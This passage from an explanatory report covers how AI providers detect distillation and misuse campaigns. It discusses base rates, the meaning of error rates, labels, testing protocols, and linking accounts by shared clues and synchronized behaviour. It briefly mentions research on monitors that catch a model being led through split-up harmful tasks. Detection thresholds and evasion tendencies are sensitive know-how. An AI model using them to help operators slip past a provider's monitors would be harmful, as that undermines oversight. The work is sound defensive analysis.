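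If 30% of the wrongly flagged accounts also fail the payment test, about 3,000 innocent accounts remain flagged alongside 3,600 campaign accounts, and precision is 55%. If 80% of them fail it, the test clears innocent accounts at the same rate as campaign accounts. Precision is then back at 31%, and the provider has cleared 900 campaign accounts without improving precision.

Two classifiers that read the same text seem especially likely to raise the same false alarms, since both may flag a security researcher's honest question about a software flaw. To check whether a payment test and a prompt test share errors, a provider should measure the payment test's error rate on innocent accounts that the prompt test has flagged. Measuring it on a random sample of customers would make the combined tests look more accurate than they are.

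The test results are also correlated for accounts that do belong to a campaign. Both tests are likely to flag a careless operator, so the payment test may confirm more than 80% of the campaign accounts that reach it. The accounts that escape detection will then belong disproportionately to careful operators.

### Requests, accounts and groups

So far each record or account has counted as one case. Axelsson also groups records into events of ten, which turns the office's million records into 100,000 events, two of them attacks. The base rate stays the same, and so does the precision at any given pair of error rates. But if the detector flags one innocent event in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day instead of 1,000. The analyst has a tenth of the work, though still only 2% of the alarms are real.

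For an AI provider, judging requests instead of accounts can change the base rate, because campaign accounts may send far more or far fewer requests than others. Suppose the invented provider's innocent accounts send an average of 20 requests a day, or about 200 million in all. If the 5,000 campaign accounts each send six requests a day, as in Moonshot's relay, campaign requests are about 0.015% of the total. If they each send 850, as Alibaba's did at their peak, the share is about 2%. A detector that catches 90% of campaign requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones would have a precision of 12% in the first case and 95% in the second. Judging single requests is therefore much less promising against a campaign that sends few requests from each account.

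Judging each request separately gives every customer many chances to be wrongly flagged. If a detector flags one innocent request in 1,000, and its errors are independent, a business that sends 1,000 innocent requests a day has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm on any given day. Banning accounts after a single flag would soon remove most of the provider's heaviest lawful users. In practice the errors cluster, so a security firm may get false flags every day while a bakery's chatbot never gets one. Several flags on one account may therefore all come from the same mistake, so it is risky to treat them as independent evidence.

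Looking at groups of accounts also helps because weak evidence adds up. Suppose 20% of campaign accounts and 5% of innocent accounts have some minor trait, such as an address from an obscure email service. Flagging every account with the trait would catch 1,000 campaign accounts and about 500,000 innocent ones, a precision of 0.2%.

Suppose the provider sorts the 10 million accounts into groups of 100, with the campaign's accounts filling 50 groups of their own, and flags every group in which at least 15 accounts have the trait. A campaign group has 20 such accounts on average and falls below 15 by chance about 8% of the time. An innocent group has five on average, and about one in 7,400 reaches 15. The provider therefore flags about 46 campaign groups and 14 innocent ones, for a precision of 77%. The base rate is still 1 in 2,000, so the improvement comes entirely from judging 100 accounts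 at once, which is the statistical case for stateful monitors.

The calculation generously assumes that the accounts have already been sorted correctly and that innocent accounts in a group have the trait independently of one another. But a lawful company's accounts may well all have the trait or all lack it.

*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tests a method that uses the timing of requests to find accounts that run on the same software. The false alarms came from companies that spread one queue of work over several accounts, because their timing looks exactly like a campaign's. In 2,000 checks of simulated individual users' keys, the main search method wrongly selected none. That result only shows, with 95% confidence, that the false-positive rate for such users is below about 0.15%, which could still mean 15,000 wrongly flagged accounts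 out of 10 million.

If the timing analysis flags all c active campaigns and all b active innocent groups that share software, its precision is c/(c + b), and an analyst has to examine 1 + b/c groups for each real campaign. With ten innocent groups per campaign, precision is about 9% and the analyst examines eleven groups to find one campaign. Making the timing analysis more sensitive would not help, because the innocent groups really do share software.

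Khilar examined three hours of records from Chutes, a platform that runs AI models for its customers. Each hour had 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts, including one group of 12 to 56 accounts that took turns sending requests. At one group per 3,000 accounts, a provider with 300,000 accounts active in an hour would have about 100 groups to examine. Three hours on one platform is a small sample, though, and Khilar could not tell whether the groups were innocent. Such groups are probably rarer at providers that tie accounts to real identities.

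Khilar therefore recommends starting with accounts that a reliable alarm, such as one based on their prompts, has already identified, and then using timing to find similar accounts. Accounts that share software with a known campaign account are much more likely to be involved in misuse than accounts in general, so the search starts from a far higher base rate.

### What "below 0.1%" means

AI companies publish few error rates for their misuse detectors, but Khilar quotes one. According to the paper, classifiers with a false-positive rate below 0.1% have banned tens of thousands of distillers' accounts, "often in less than two hours" after each one joined a campaign. The paper's source is Anthropic's post of 12 October 2026, *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*.

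Xu (许, 2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a news report on the same post for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, instead attributes the 0.1% to a two-stage classifier that blocks individual requests meant to extract the reasoning Claude writes before it answers. Xu reports the bans separately, saying that some accounts were banned within two hours of starting an attack. If Xu is right, the 0.1% is not an error rate for bans, and Khilar has merged two statements.

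The two readings have very different consequences. Suppose first that the false-positive rate applies to accounts, that the classifier catches 90% of campaign accounts, and that there are 24,000 of them, as in Anthropic's February disclosure. If Anthropic had a million accounts, at least 96% of those flagged would be campaign accounts. With 10 million accounts, the share would be at least 68%, and with 100 million, at least 18%. These are minimums because Anthropic says the rate is "below" 0.1%, and it may be much lower. Anthropic has not said how many accounts it has, so outsiders cannot tell which of these percentages applies.

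Applying a 0.1% false-positive rate to requests instead of accounts could produce more mistakes, but each would do less harm. For example, if a service handled a billion requests a day, the classifier could wrongly block up to a million of them. A customer can usually tolerate a failed request, but a wrongful ban can shut down a business until someone hears its appeal. A 0.1% rate may therefore be reasonable for blocking requests but far too high for banning accounts.

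Xu reports that since 24 September 2026 Anthropic has again charged for requests that its safeguards block, provided the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. This condition is sensible for the average honest customer, because fewer than one innocent request in 1,000 is blocked and charged for. Most blocked requests could still be innocent, however. If only one request in 100,000 were an extraction attempt, and the false-positive rate were close to 0.1%, innocent users would pay about 99% of these charges. Customers whose ordinary work resembles an attack would also be charged for blocked requests much more often than average.

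A third possible meaning of "false-positive rate" is the share of alarms that are wrong, as people sometimes use the term. If fewer than 0.1% of the bans were mistakes, tens of thousands of bans would include at most a few dozen innocent accounts. A company could remove the ambiguity by saying what it counted and what it divided by.

The October post also reports that, on early evidence, Anthropic's new methods have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. That figure should not be used as a detection rate in Bayes' theorem. According to Xu, the methods include limits on who can access Claude's reasoning, which can reduce the harvest without detecting anyone. Anthropic also cannot directly count the data taken by distillers it has not noticed.

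## Training and testing a detector without reliable labels

Applying Bayes' theorem requires a detection rate and a false-positive rate. A tester can measure these only on cases whose true nature is already known. A case's *label* records what it is, such as "genuine" or "fraudulent" for a payment. Banks use labelled payments to train and test their statistical models, although many labels arrive late and some are wrong. AI providers have fewer labels and less reason to trust them.

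### What a bank's model learns from

A bank adds the card's history to each payment as numbers called features. Most are counts, sums or averages over a window of time. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues give the example of the average amount spent per week or month.

Suppose someone pays €400 with a card that usually makes two payments a day, worth €60 in total. The system finds nine payments worth €2,100 in the past 24 hours, which is 4.5 times the usual number and 35 times the usual sum. Those ratios are suspicious even though €400 is an ordinary price. An AI provider can compute similar features for an account, such as the number of requests it made in the past hour or the number of network addresses it used that week.

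A bank's fraud labels come from two sources. Investigators label the payments on the cards they check, usually soon after the alert. For all other payments, the bank waits for cardholders to report fraud, but they may not read their statements for weeks, and the dispute paperwork adds further delay. After a set period, such as a month, the bank counts every undisputed payment as genuine, so any fraud the cardholder overlooks enters the training data labelled as genuine.

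The investigators' labels are recent, but they cover only the cards that looked most suspicious. In principle, the bank could also ask investigators to check some less suspicious payments that would be more useful for training the model. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues think investigators would ignore such requests, since every call about a probably legitimate payment replaces a call about a risky one.

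### An experiment with 75 million payments

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues measured how much these problems matter in two datasets of online payments by European cardholders. The first has about 22 million payments over 136 days starting in September 2013, and the second has about 55 million over 296 days starting in August 2014. About 0.2% of the payments were fraudulent.

The researchers replayed the payments day by day. Each day a model picked 100 cards for investigators to check, and the researchers revealed the labels for those cards immediately and the labels for all other payments a week later. They also hid the card numbers so that a model couldn't learn to recognise cards with an earlier fraud. That would be useless in practice because the bank would already have blocked those cards.

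The table shows average results for the larger dataset. The last column shows the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen fraudulent payment above a randomly chosen genuine one.

| Labels used in training | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked | Fraud ranked above genuine payment |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' labels and late labels, in two models whose scores are averaged | 37 | 94% |
| Investigators' labels only | 32 | 87% |
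| Correct labels for every payment of the past week (impossible in practice) | 30 | 96% |
| Both kinds of label, mixed in one model | 25 | 91% |
| Late labels only | 25 | 94% |

Training separate models on the two kinds of label found 12 more fraudulent cards per 100 checks than training one model on both. The larger dataset has about 185,000 payments a day, so the labels from 100 cards have little influence on a single model trained on all the data.

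The impossible model was the best at ranking payments overall but came third at choosing which ones investigators should review each day. Investigators see only the top of the list, and a model trained on borderline cases is better at sorting the payments there. A provider that chose its detector by how well it ranked all cases could easily pick the wrong one.

Delayed labels also reduced the amount of fraud found. The impossible model and the one with late labels both trained on about a week of payments, but the second model's payments were a week older, and it found five fewer fraudulent cards per 100. In a further test, the researchers delayed labels by 15 days. A model retrained daily on these late labels found 24 fraudulent cards per 100 checks, against 23 for a model that was never retrained. In the smaller dataset the gap was wider, at 24 against 20.

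A standard correction for a lopsided sample is to give more weight to the kinds of case that are underrepresented. When the researchers tried this on the investigators' labels, the detector found fewer fraudulent cards (26 instead of 32). The payments most likely to be fraud were also the most likely to be checked, so the correction gave the least weight to the most useful examples. It did work in a comparison where the researchers drew the sample at random from payments above €500.

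The number of fraudulent cards each model found also rose and fell with the amount of fraud, and it peaked for every model in February 2015, the month with the most fraud. If an AI provider's alerts become more accurate one month, the cause may be an increase in misuse rather than a better detector.

### Payments that the bank blocks

These experiments cover only payments that the bank authorised. When a rule blocks a payment, no money moves and no cardholder complains, so the bank never learns whether the payment was fraudulent. If the bank labels all blocked payments as fraud, its model will learn the rules' mistakes. If it leaves them out, the training data will lack the most blatant frauds, and the bank cannot tell how many honest customers it turns away.

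One remedy is to let a small random sample of blocked payments through. Suppose the rules block 10,000 payments a month and the bank releases 100 of them at random. If 40 turn out to be fraudulent, then about 40% of all the blocked payments were probably fraudulent (between 30% and 50%, allowing for chance), and the rules are blocking about 6,000 honest payments a month. The test costs the bank the refunds it owes to the 40 defrauded cardholders.

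This is much harder to defend for dangerous AI requests. An AI company that answered 1% of the requests it normally blocks would be giving some people the help it has most reason to refuse. A refund can't undo the harm from a weapon or a hacked hospital, and the victims never agreed to take part in the experiment. The company would probably not get its label either, because AI requests have no equivalent of the cardholder who later reports whether a charge was fraudulent.

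Letting through a small sample of requests that would otherwise be blocked is easier to justify for illicit distillation, where the provider bears much of the loss and a hundred extra answers among millions make little difference. For dangerous requests, investigators can instead read a random sample of blocked prompts without the model answering them. The text of a prompt often makes it obvious that a block was a mistake, although ambiguous requests, such as those from security researchers, would stay ambiguous.

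### Why anomaly detection did better in papers than in service

Network defenders faced a different form of the label problem. Anomaly detection seems to avoid it because it needs no examples of attacks. By 2010 researchers had published a great many anomaly detection systems, but few organisations relied on them. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) by comparing intrusion detection with tasks where machine learning had succeeded, such as recommending products and filtering spam.

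One difference is that mistakes do more harm in intrusion detection. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. Another is that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at spotting something new. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector has examples of normal traffic only, so it has to treat anything unfamiliar as suspect. This works in a closed world, where the training data include every kind of normal activity.

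Even on a single real network with no attack under way, the volume of traffic, the length of connections and the mix of programs can all change a great deal within hours. When the software finds something unusual, the analyst still has to work out whether it is harmful, a problem Sommer and Paxson call the semantic gap. The answer often depends on local rules, since one network may allow file-sharing that another forbids.

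Researchers also lacked good test data, because organisations are reluctant to share records of their users' traffic. Many papers relied on simulated traffic produced for the US defence research agency DARPA in 1998 and 1999, which was badly out of date by 2010. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to pick a narrow task and find out why a detector catches what it does, rather than abandon machine learning.

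The semantic gap is narrower for an AI provider in one respect, because an investigator can read the prompts behind an alarm. But unusual behaviour is not a reliable sign of a campaign. The accounts in Moonshot's relay looked ordinary, and an honest customer with an odd hobby may behave unlike any other customer. Sommer and Paxson's advice implies that a provider should search for particular kinds of campaign, such as many accounts collecting the same sort of training data, rather than for unusual accounts in general.

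### Ten common errors in testing

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined whether security researchers had become more careful. It covered 30 papers from the field's four leading conferences over the previous decade. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten errors, and every paper had at least three. The table shows how many papers each error fully affected, calculated from percentages in a shorter version of the study, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024). The last column gives an example of how an AI provider might make the same error.

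| Error | Papers out of 30 | Possible example at an AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| The data do not represent real traffic | 18 | All the examples of misuse come from campaigns that investigators caught |
| The training uses information that would not be available in practice | 17 | A detector tested on September's traffic learns from labels that arrived in October |
| The test takes place only in a laboratory | 14 | Testers use only simulated conversations |
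| The measure does not suit the task | 10 | The provider reports overall accuracy |
| The model relies on an accidental clue | 6 | The misuse examples all use one obsolete software version |
| There is no proper comparison with other methods | 6 | Nobody tries a simple count of requests |
| The test ignores attacks on the detector | 5 | Testers assume that operators never change their behaviour |
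| Labels are wrong or unstable | 3 | Every banned account counts as proven misuse |
| Testers choose settings on the test data | 3 | Testers pick the alarm threshold that gives the best final score |
| The interpretation ignores the base rate | 3 | A 1% false-positive rate passes for a small number of false alarms |

Including partly affected papers raises the count for the first error in the table to 27 papers and for the second to 22. The reviewers chose papers they considered representative, not a random sample, so the exact shares may not hold for the whole field. They gave authors the benefit of the doubt when a paper was unclear.

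Arp and colleagues also reran some experiments to measure how much the errors mattered. Researchers who study Android malware often collect harmless apps mostly from Google's official store and malicious ones mostly from Chinese app stores. DREBIN, a well-known detector, caught 96% of the malware in such a collection, but only 85% when the malicious apps came from Google's store too. It had used the web address of Google's store as one of the strongest signs of a harmless app, so it had partly learned to tell the stores apart. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so that figure alone would not have revealed the problem.

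In another experiment, Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune, a complex neural-network intrusion detector, with a simple rule that only counted packets in ten-second windows. The test data simulated an infection by Mirai, a program that takes over household devices. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Kitsune detected 88% of the malicious packets and the simple rule detected 99.6%. The simulated attack was so conspicuous that almost any method would have detected it, but nobody could have known this without trying the simple rule. Arp and colleagues don't recommend counting packets as a defence.

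A test built from planted or simulated AI misuse could have either flaw. Pramod and colleagues avoided part of the first flaw in their set of split-up harmful tasks, because the same language model wrote the replies and tool outputs in both the harmful and the innocent transcripts. A monitor therefore can't succeed just by recognising which model wrote the text. The transcripts are still simulated, and Pramod and colleagues expect their results to overstate real safety because real attackers can be more inventive.

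### Have researchers improved since?

Arp and colleagues asked 135 authors whose papers they had reviewed to respond, and 49 replied, representing 13 of the 30 papers. All of them agreed that their own paper might suffer from at least one of the errors. On average they accepted 2.8 errors, while the reviewers had found at least three in every paper. People who took the criticism badly may have been less likely to answer. Battista Biggio agreed in a published commentary, *Machine learning in computer security is difficult to fix* (Biggio, 2024), that reality is quite different from the impressive performance in many papers.

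*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) followed up with a review of all 72 papers on language models from leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. It checked for nine errors that matter especially with such models and found at least one in every paper. The papers discussed only about 16% of these problems. In about 65% of the papers, the model had seen, or probably had seen, test data during training.

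The most common error, found in 53 papers, was failing to identify the exact version of the model used. To test whether this matters, Evertz and colleagues repeated an experiment on detecting hateful posts in which the model had been reported as "GPT-4". One version of GPT-4 caught 82% of the hateful posts. A later version, given the same instructions, caught 41%, although a larger share of the posts it flagged were hateful. A provider that uses a language model as its monitor could halve its detection rate by updating the model, even if the traffic stayed the same.

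### Where an AI provider's labels come from

AI providers can get labels from investigators, outside tips, partner companies, and test campaigns that their own staff plant.

The investigators' labels have the same weakness as a bank's, because investigators mostly review accounts that an existing detector has flagged. These labels can also make a test circular. If investigators linked 500 accounts because the accounts shared a payment card, a detector that looks for shared cards will find nearly all of them, and the tester learns only that the detector's results match the investigators' labels.

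Checking accounts at random would avoid this, but it would take many reviews. The hypothetical provider's prompt test missed 500 campaign accounts, or about one in 20,000 of the accounts it did not flag, so an investigator would have to review about 20,000 of those accounts, on average, to find one. Drawing more of the sample from accounts just below the alarm threshold would probably find missed accounts sooner, but the tester would then have to correct for the uneven sampling.

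Tips from outsiders make good test cases because they do not depend on the provider's detector. If tips identify 200 campaign accounts and the detector had already flagged 120 of them, its detection rate is about 60% for the kind of campaign that produces tips. Scams and fake comments produce tips because outsiders see the results. An operator who quietly collects a model's answers for training gives outsiders little to report.

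Partner companies can help identify operators who use several providers, but they have no information about those who use only one. Sharing labels also spreads errors. If one company wrongly bans a research lab and another copies the label, the second ban will look like independent confirmation of the first.

Only planted campaigns let staff count exactly how many accounts a detector missed, because staff run these harmless imitations themselves and know every account in them. However, they can only plant the kinds of campaign they think of. The planted accounts may also share accidental features, such as having all been created in the same week, and a detector trained on them could learn those features, just as DREBIN learned the address of Google's store.

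Bans are not reliable labels by themselves. Some innocent customers will move to a competitor instead of appealing, so a provider cannot assume that a customer who does not appeal was guilty in the way that a bank assumes an undisputed payment was genuine.

Labels also need dates, because an owner may use an account legitimately for a year before selling it to a reseller. Pramod and colleagues apply the same idea within a conversation. They mark the point where the model first commits to something harmful, and they give a monitor no credit for raising an alarm before that point.

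Providers could also use a language model to label millions of conversations cheaply. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on this and concludes that people still have to check the results. In one study it cites, some models labelled too little text as abusive, while others, including GPT-3.5, labelled too much. Those models are old, and current ones are surely better. But if a provider uses closely related models to label the test data and to detect misuse, both may make the same mistakes, and the test will not reveal them.

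### When honest customers change

Even perfect labels go out of date, a problem researchers call concept drift. In card payments, it happens because criminals adopt new methods and honest people shop differently at Christmas. AI providers also cause it each time they release a model or a product.

Suppose the hypothetical provider flags accounts that send more requests per day than 99.9% of innocent accounts, which produces 10,000 false alarms. It then launches a coding tool that makes hundreds of requests per task. If 2% of its customers adopt the tool and exceed the limit, false alarms rise to about 210,000. The launch can also hide misuse, because a campaign that sends automated requests all night is less conspicuous once many honest accounts do the same.

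A model release also weakens some of the clues in threat reports, such as the MiniMax campaign's quick move to a new Claude model. Many honest customers probably switch soon after a release too, so an investigator needs to know how quickly those customers switched before giving a suspect's quick move much weight as evidence.

One partial answer is to compare each account with similar accounts on the same day. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues mention a method like this from card fraud, peer group analysis, which groups customers by profile and looks for departures from typical behaviour. A provider could compare users of the new coding tool with one another, although there would be few of them in the first days. It could also retrain its model of normal traffic after every launch, but the model might then learn to treat an active campaign as normal, and the campaign's operator might even try to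 make this happen.

### A test protocol

A provider can avoid most of these errors by planning the test before anyone looks at the results. The dates below are only an example.

1. Split the data by time. Train the detector on traffic from January to June, using only the labels that the provider had by 30 June. Use July to choose the settings, and test on August. Wait until November to score the test, so that late tips and finished investigations can correct the August labels.
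2. Keep campaigns whole. If a campaign has 1,000 accounts and a random 800 go into the training data, finding the other 200 is easy and says little about new campaigns. Put all the accounts of one operator on the same side of the split, and do the same for a reseller or a lawful firm with forty accounts. If a campaign runs from June into August, report its later accounts separately, since finding more accounts of a known operator is a different task.
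3. Count campaigns as well as accounts. A test set may contain 20,000 bad accounts that belong to only 20 campaigns. If the detector finds 18 of the 20, its true detection rate for similar campaigns could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.
4. Use realistic base rates. Test on all of August's innocent traffic or a large random sample of it, including security firms and other customers whose work resembles misuse. Even with no false alarms at all, it takes about 30,000 independent innocent accounts to show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.01%. If the test set contains extra misuse, recalculate precision for several plausible base rates.
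5. Fix the threshold in advance. Write down the threshold, the exact version of any language model and its instructions before opening the August data, and run the test once. Anyone who adjusts the threshold afterwards needs a new month of data.
6. Try something simple on the same data, such as a count of requests or a list of known payment cards. If it does as well as the detector, either the test is too easy or the detector is too complicated.
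7. Run the detector on live traffic without acting on its alarms, while a separate team plants campaigns. Investigators should then check a sample of the accounts it flags and a sample of those it does not. For dangerous misuse, the existing safeguards have to stay on during this trial.

By the time the provider scores the August test in November, it may have released another model, and some of the results will be out of date because customers' behavior has changed. Scoring the test earlier would mean relying on incomplete labels. Planted campaigns and quick reviews of new alarms can help in the meantime because they don't depend on outside tips.

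## Linking accounts that share an operator

Banning one account does little to stop a campaign that has hundreds more. A provider that has found a few of the accounts needs to find the rest without flagging customers who merely resemble them. It can look for details the accounts share, such as a payment card, and compare how they behave over time.

### What accounts can have in common

| Clue | Why one operator's accounts may share it | Innocent accounts that may share it too |
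|---|---|---|
| Payment card or billing address | New cards are harder to get than new email addresses | Departments of one firm, or clients of an agency that pays their bills |
| Device used at sign-up | The operator opens many accounts on one computer | People using a library computer, or clients whose accounts an agency set up |
| Network address | The operator sends requests from a few servers | Students at one university, or customers of one cloud platform |
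| Sign-up pattern | A program opens accounts minutes apart under similar names | A class or a group of new employees registering during a training session |
| Client settings, such as the software version and how long it waits before retrying | One program sends all the requests | Everyone else who uses that program |

A shared detail, such as a network address, is stronger evidence that two accounts are connected when few other people share it. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) reports that on one day at Facebook, most network addresses had fewer than 100 active users, but a few had more than 100,000. Two accounts on an address with three users probably have some connection. An address with 100,000 users produces about five billion pairs of accounts, nearly all of which belong to unrelated people.

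Cao and colleagues also traced some campaign traffic to hosting companies and to Amazon's cloud. Few people browse Facebook from a rented server, so traffic from one is a useful warning sign there. It is a much weaker sign for an AI provider, because many business customers run their software on the same clouds.

Matching client settings can wrongly suggest that accounts share an operator, because unrelated people often use the same program. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, examined 513 open-source projects that repackage free access to AI models against the providers' terms. The most popular had more than 75,000 stars, which are bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub. The projects contained 1,588 separate routes to a model, and on 304 of them the software could choose or rotate among several accounts. Two unrelated operators may therefore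 run the same rotation program with the same default settings.

### Adding up the evidence

An investigator can combine clues using *likelihood ratios*. A clue's likelihood ratio is how many times more often it occurs among pairs of accounts with the same operator than among pairs with different operators. In an invented example, half of all same-operator pairs share a payment card, but only one in 100,000 other pairs does, so a shared card has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.00001, or 50,000. In the same example, a shared network range has a ratio of 20, and matching client settings have a ratio of 10.

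The calculation starts with the odds that two accounts picked at random share an operator, here 1 to 1,000,000. Those odds would be reasonable for the hypothetical provider with 10 million accounts. Its accounts form about 50 trillion pairs, and a campaign with 5,000 accounts contains about 12.5 million of those pairs, or one in four million. Lawful firms with several accounts add more pairs that share an operator.

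If the clues are independent, Bayes' theorem lets the investigator multiply the starting odds by each ratio in turn:

(1 / 1,000,000) × 50,000 × 20 × 10 = 10

The odds are now 10 to 1 that the two accounts share an operator, a probability of about 91%. Without the card, the odds are 200 / 1,000,000, or 1 to 5,000. A provider may well have no card to compare, such as when customers pay through a cloud platform. For each pair of accounts with a shared operator, thousands of unrelated pairs would also match on network range and settings, though the match might look striking to someone who had examined only these two accounts.

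Multiplying the ratios gives the wrong odds when two clues have the same cause. Suppose both accounts belong to customers of a cloud platform that offers a template for AI software. Anyone who uses the template gets an address in the platform's range and the template's client settings. Once the investigator knows that two accounts share the range, matching settings are about as likely for accounts with different operators as for accounts with the same one, so the ratio for matching settings is close to 1 instead of 10. The correct odds are 1 to 1. An investigator who multiplied all three ratios would expect about 9 of every 100 links to be wrong, but 50 would be.

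The ratios are also uncertain. A provider can estimate how often strangers share a clue by comparing random pairs of customers. It is harder to estimate how often accounts with the same operator share it, because investigators may have found some of the known campaigns through shared cards.

A shared card proves only that the same person or company paid for both accounts. An advertising agency may pay for the accounts of 50 clients who each write their own prompts. If one client runs a scam, the other 49 share a card with a scammer.

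### From pairs to groups

Links between pairs form an *account graph*, a network in which each account is a point and a line joins two accounts when the evidence connecting them is strong enough. The simplest way to divide the graph into groups is to remove the weak lines and treat each set of accounts that are still connected, directly or through others, as one group, called a connected component. Computers can find these components quickly, even among millions of accounts.

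The drawback is that an account can join a group through one link to one member. If each link has odds of 10 to 1 of being correct and the errors are independent, an account five links away from a seed account has only about a 62% chance that all five links are correct. An analyst who sees a single cluster may not notice that its most distant accounts depend on such a chain.

Even a very low rate of false links can join most of a provider's accounts into one group. With 10 million accounts, falsely linking one in every 5 million unrelated pairs gives each account two false links on average. If those links fell at random, about 80% of accounts would end up in a single group. A false-positive rate that would be excellent for judging single accounts can therefore be too high to be useful for judging pairs.

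Busy accounts cause a similar problem. Khilar tried linking accounts when a request on one often started within a second of an answer ending on another, which can happen when the same program uses both. This worked fairly well in a laboratory. But in real traffic from Chutes, the largest accounts finished a request every few milliseconds, so almost any request started just after one of theirs ended, and the method linked unrelated accounts through them.

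A provider can ignore addresses and other items that too many accounts share, or require two unrelated clues for each link. It can also keep only groups whose members have many links to one another. These methods don't help when one reseller's accounts carry requests from several companies, as in the Alibaba case.

### Accounts that act in step

Social networks have looked for groups of accounts that do the same things at about the same times. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that Facebook used against fake Likes, which people buy to make a Page look popular. A seller controls a limited number of accounts and must use them for many customers, so the same accounts keep liking the same Pages.

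CopyCatch looks for at least *n* users who liked the same *m* Pages, with the Likes for each Page falling inside a short time window. Each Page has its own window, so the group might like one Page on Monday and another on Thursday. The system also accepts partial matches, such as users who match on 90% of the Pages.

Finding the largest such group exactly would take far too long on a network of Facebook's size, so CopyCatch starts from thousands of randomly chosen Likes and improves each guess step by step:

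1. It takes a set of Pages and a time window for each one, and finds the users who fit.
2. It shifts each window to include as many suspicious users and Likes as possible.
3. It replaces a Page with another if the new Page covers the same users and adds more.
4. It repeats these steps until the group stops improving or it reaches a fixed number of rounds.

Beutel and colleagues ran the system on up to 10.4 billion Likes. Investigators examined 22 randomly chosen groups that it had caught in February 2013 and confirmed that the Likes in all 22 were fraudulent. Only five of the groups used fake accounts. In the other 17, someone had gained control of real people's accounts, mostly through malicious browser extensions. The system had linked the accounts correctly, but banning them would have punished many victims. Facebook instead removed some of the accounts' recent Likes and stopped them from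 liking Pages for a month. An AI provider that bans linked accounts could likewise punish customers whose API keys were stolen.

To find out how many attacks the system missed, the researchers also planted 20 in an artificial network with 410 million links. One run found nearly all the attacking accounts in the larger attacks and flagged no innocent users. It had trouble with the smallest attacks, which had 50 users and 25 Pages each and barely met the definition of an attack.

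CopyCatch in effect limits what a whole group can do, which a limit on each account's own volume does not. With illustrative settings of 20 users, five Pages and one week, a group that has already liked four Pages together must add fewer than 20 Likes a week, or about three a day, to each further Page to avoid meeting the definition, even if it has 1,000 accounts.

A person can like a Page only once but can log in or upload photos many times. Cao and colleagues built SynchroTrap, another system at Facebook, to handle repeated actions. Two actions match if they involve the same object, such as a network address or a Page, and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The system calculates the share of two accounts' actions that match, called their Jaccard similarity. If each account logged in ten times from one address and eight of those logins matched, there would be 12 distinct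 actions, counting each matched pair once, and the similarity would be 8/12, or 67%.

SynchroTrap links pairs of accounts whose similarity is above a threshold and treats each connected component as a group. To save time, it compares only accounts that share an address or a target. It also discards small groups, because Facebook's security team had found that almost all the accounts in groups of more than 200 were malicious.

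In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram, involving more than two million accounts. Security specialists checked random samples and put its precision at 99.0% for Page Likes, 99.7% for Instagram follows, and 100% for logins, photo uploads and app installations. Even at 99.0% precision, about 7,300 of the 730,000 accounts caught for Page Likes would still belong to innocent users. In the three areas where Facebook already had other detectors, those detectors had missed at least 70% of the accounts SynchroTrap found.

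An AI provider would need to adapt the method. Most people on a social network act a few times a day at varied hours, so strangers rarely match repeatedly. But with a one-hour window, two lawful businesses whose software calls a model every minute would match all day. If they also used the same cloud addresses, their similarity would be close to 100%. A minimum group size of 200 would keep a firm with forty API keys from being flagged, but it would also miss small campaigns.

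### Unusually dense groups

Accounts run by one operator may be linked unusually densely even if they never act at the same time. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that looks for such groups without using timing. In its simplest form, the algorithm scores a group by dividing the number of links inside it by the number of members. An AI provider could treat both accounts and network addresses as members, and link each account to the addresses it has used.

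Suppose 100 accounts have each used the same 20 addresses. The group has 2,000 links and 120 members, for a score of 2,000/120, or 16.7. Adding 100 customers who have each used just one of those addresses would lower the score to 2,100/220, or 9.5. The algorithm would therefore leave those customers out, whereas a connected component would include them all.

Fraudar starts with the entire network and repeatedly removes the member that contributes least to the score until none are left. It returns the highest-scoring group found along the way. Hooi and colleagues proved that this group scores at least half as high as the best possible group. They also proved that fraudsters cannot lower their group's score by adding links to honest accounts or products, because those links lie outside the group.

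On a 2009 snapshot of Twitter with 1.47 billion follows, the algorithm found one set of 4,031 accounts and another of 4,313, with 68% of all possible follows between them. Many of the accounts had tweeted advertisements for services that supply followers. Schaffhauser (2016), in *Carnegie Mellon Algorithm Uncovers Online Social Site Fraudsters*, reports that the researchers labelled 57% of the followers in the group and 40% of the accounts they followed as fraudulent, compared with 12% and 25% in comparison groups. However, a provider that banned the whole group would also have banned thousands of accounts without a fraud label.

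A lawful firm's accounts can be just as densely linked. If all forty use the same 20 servers, they score 800/60, or 13.3, which is higher than the score for the mixed group of 200 accounts in the example. Density helps separate firms and campaigns from strangers who happen to share an address, but it does not separate a firm from a campaign.

### Two kinds of evidence

Network defenders tackled this problem when looking for botnets, which are groups of infected computers controlled by one person. *BotMiner*, by Gu, Perdisci and colleagues, grouped the computers on a network in two separate ways and compared the results.

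BotMiner grouped computers once by how they communicated and once by suspicious activity, such as sending spam or scanning other machines for weaknesses. To compare communication, it recorded how often each computer contacted each outside address, how many packets it sent per connection, how large they were and how fast the data moved. It then looked for computers that appeared together in both groupings.

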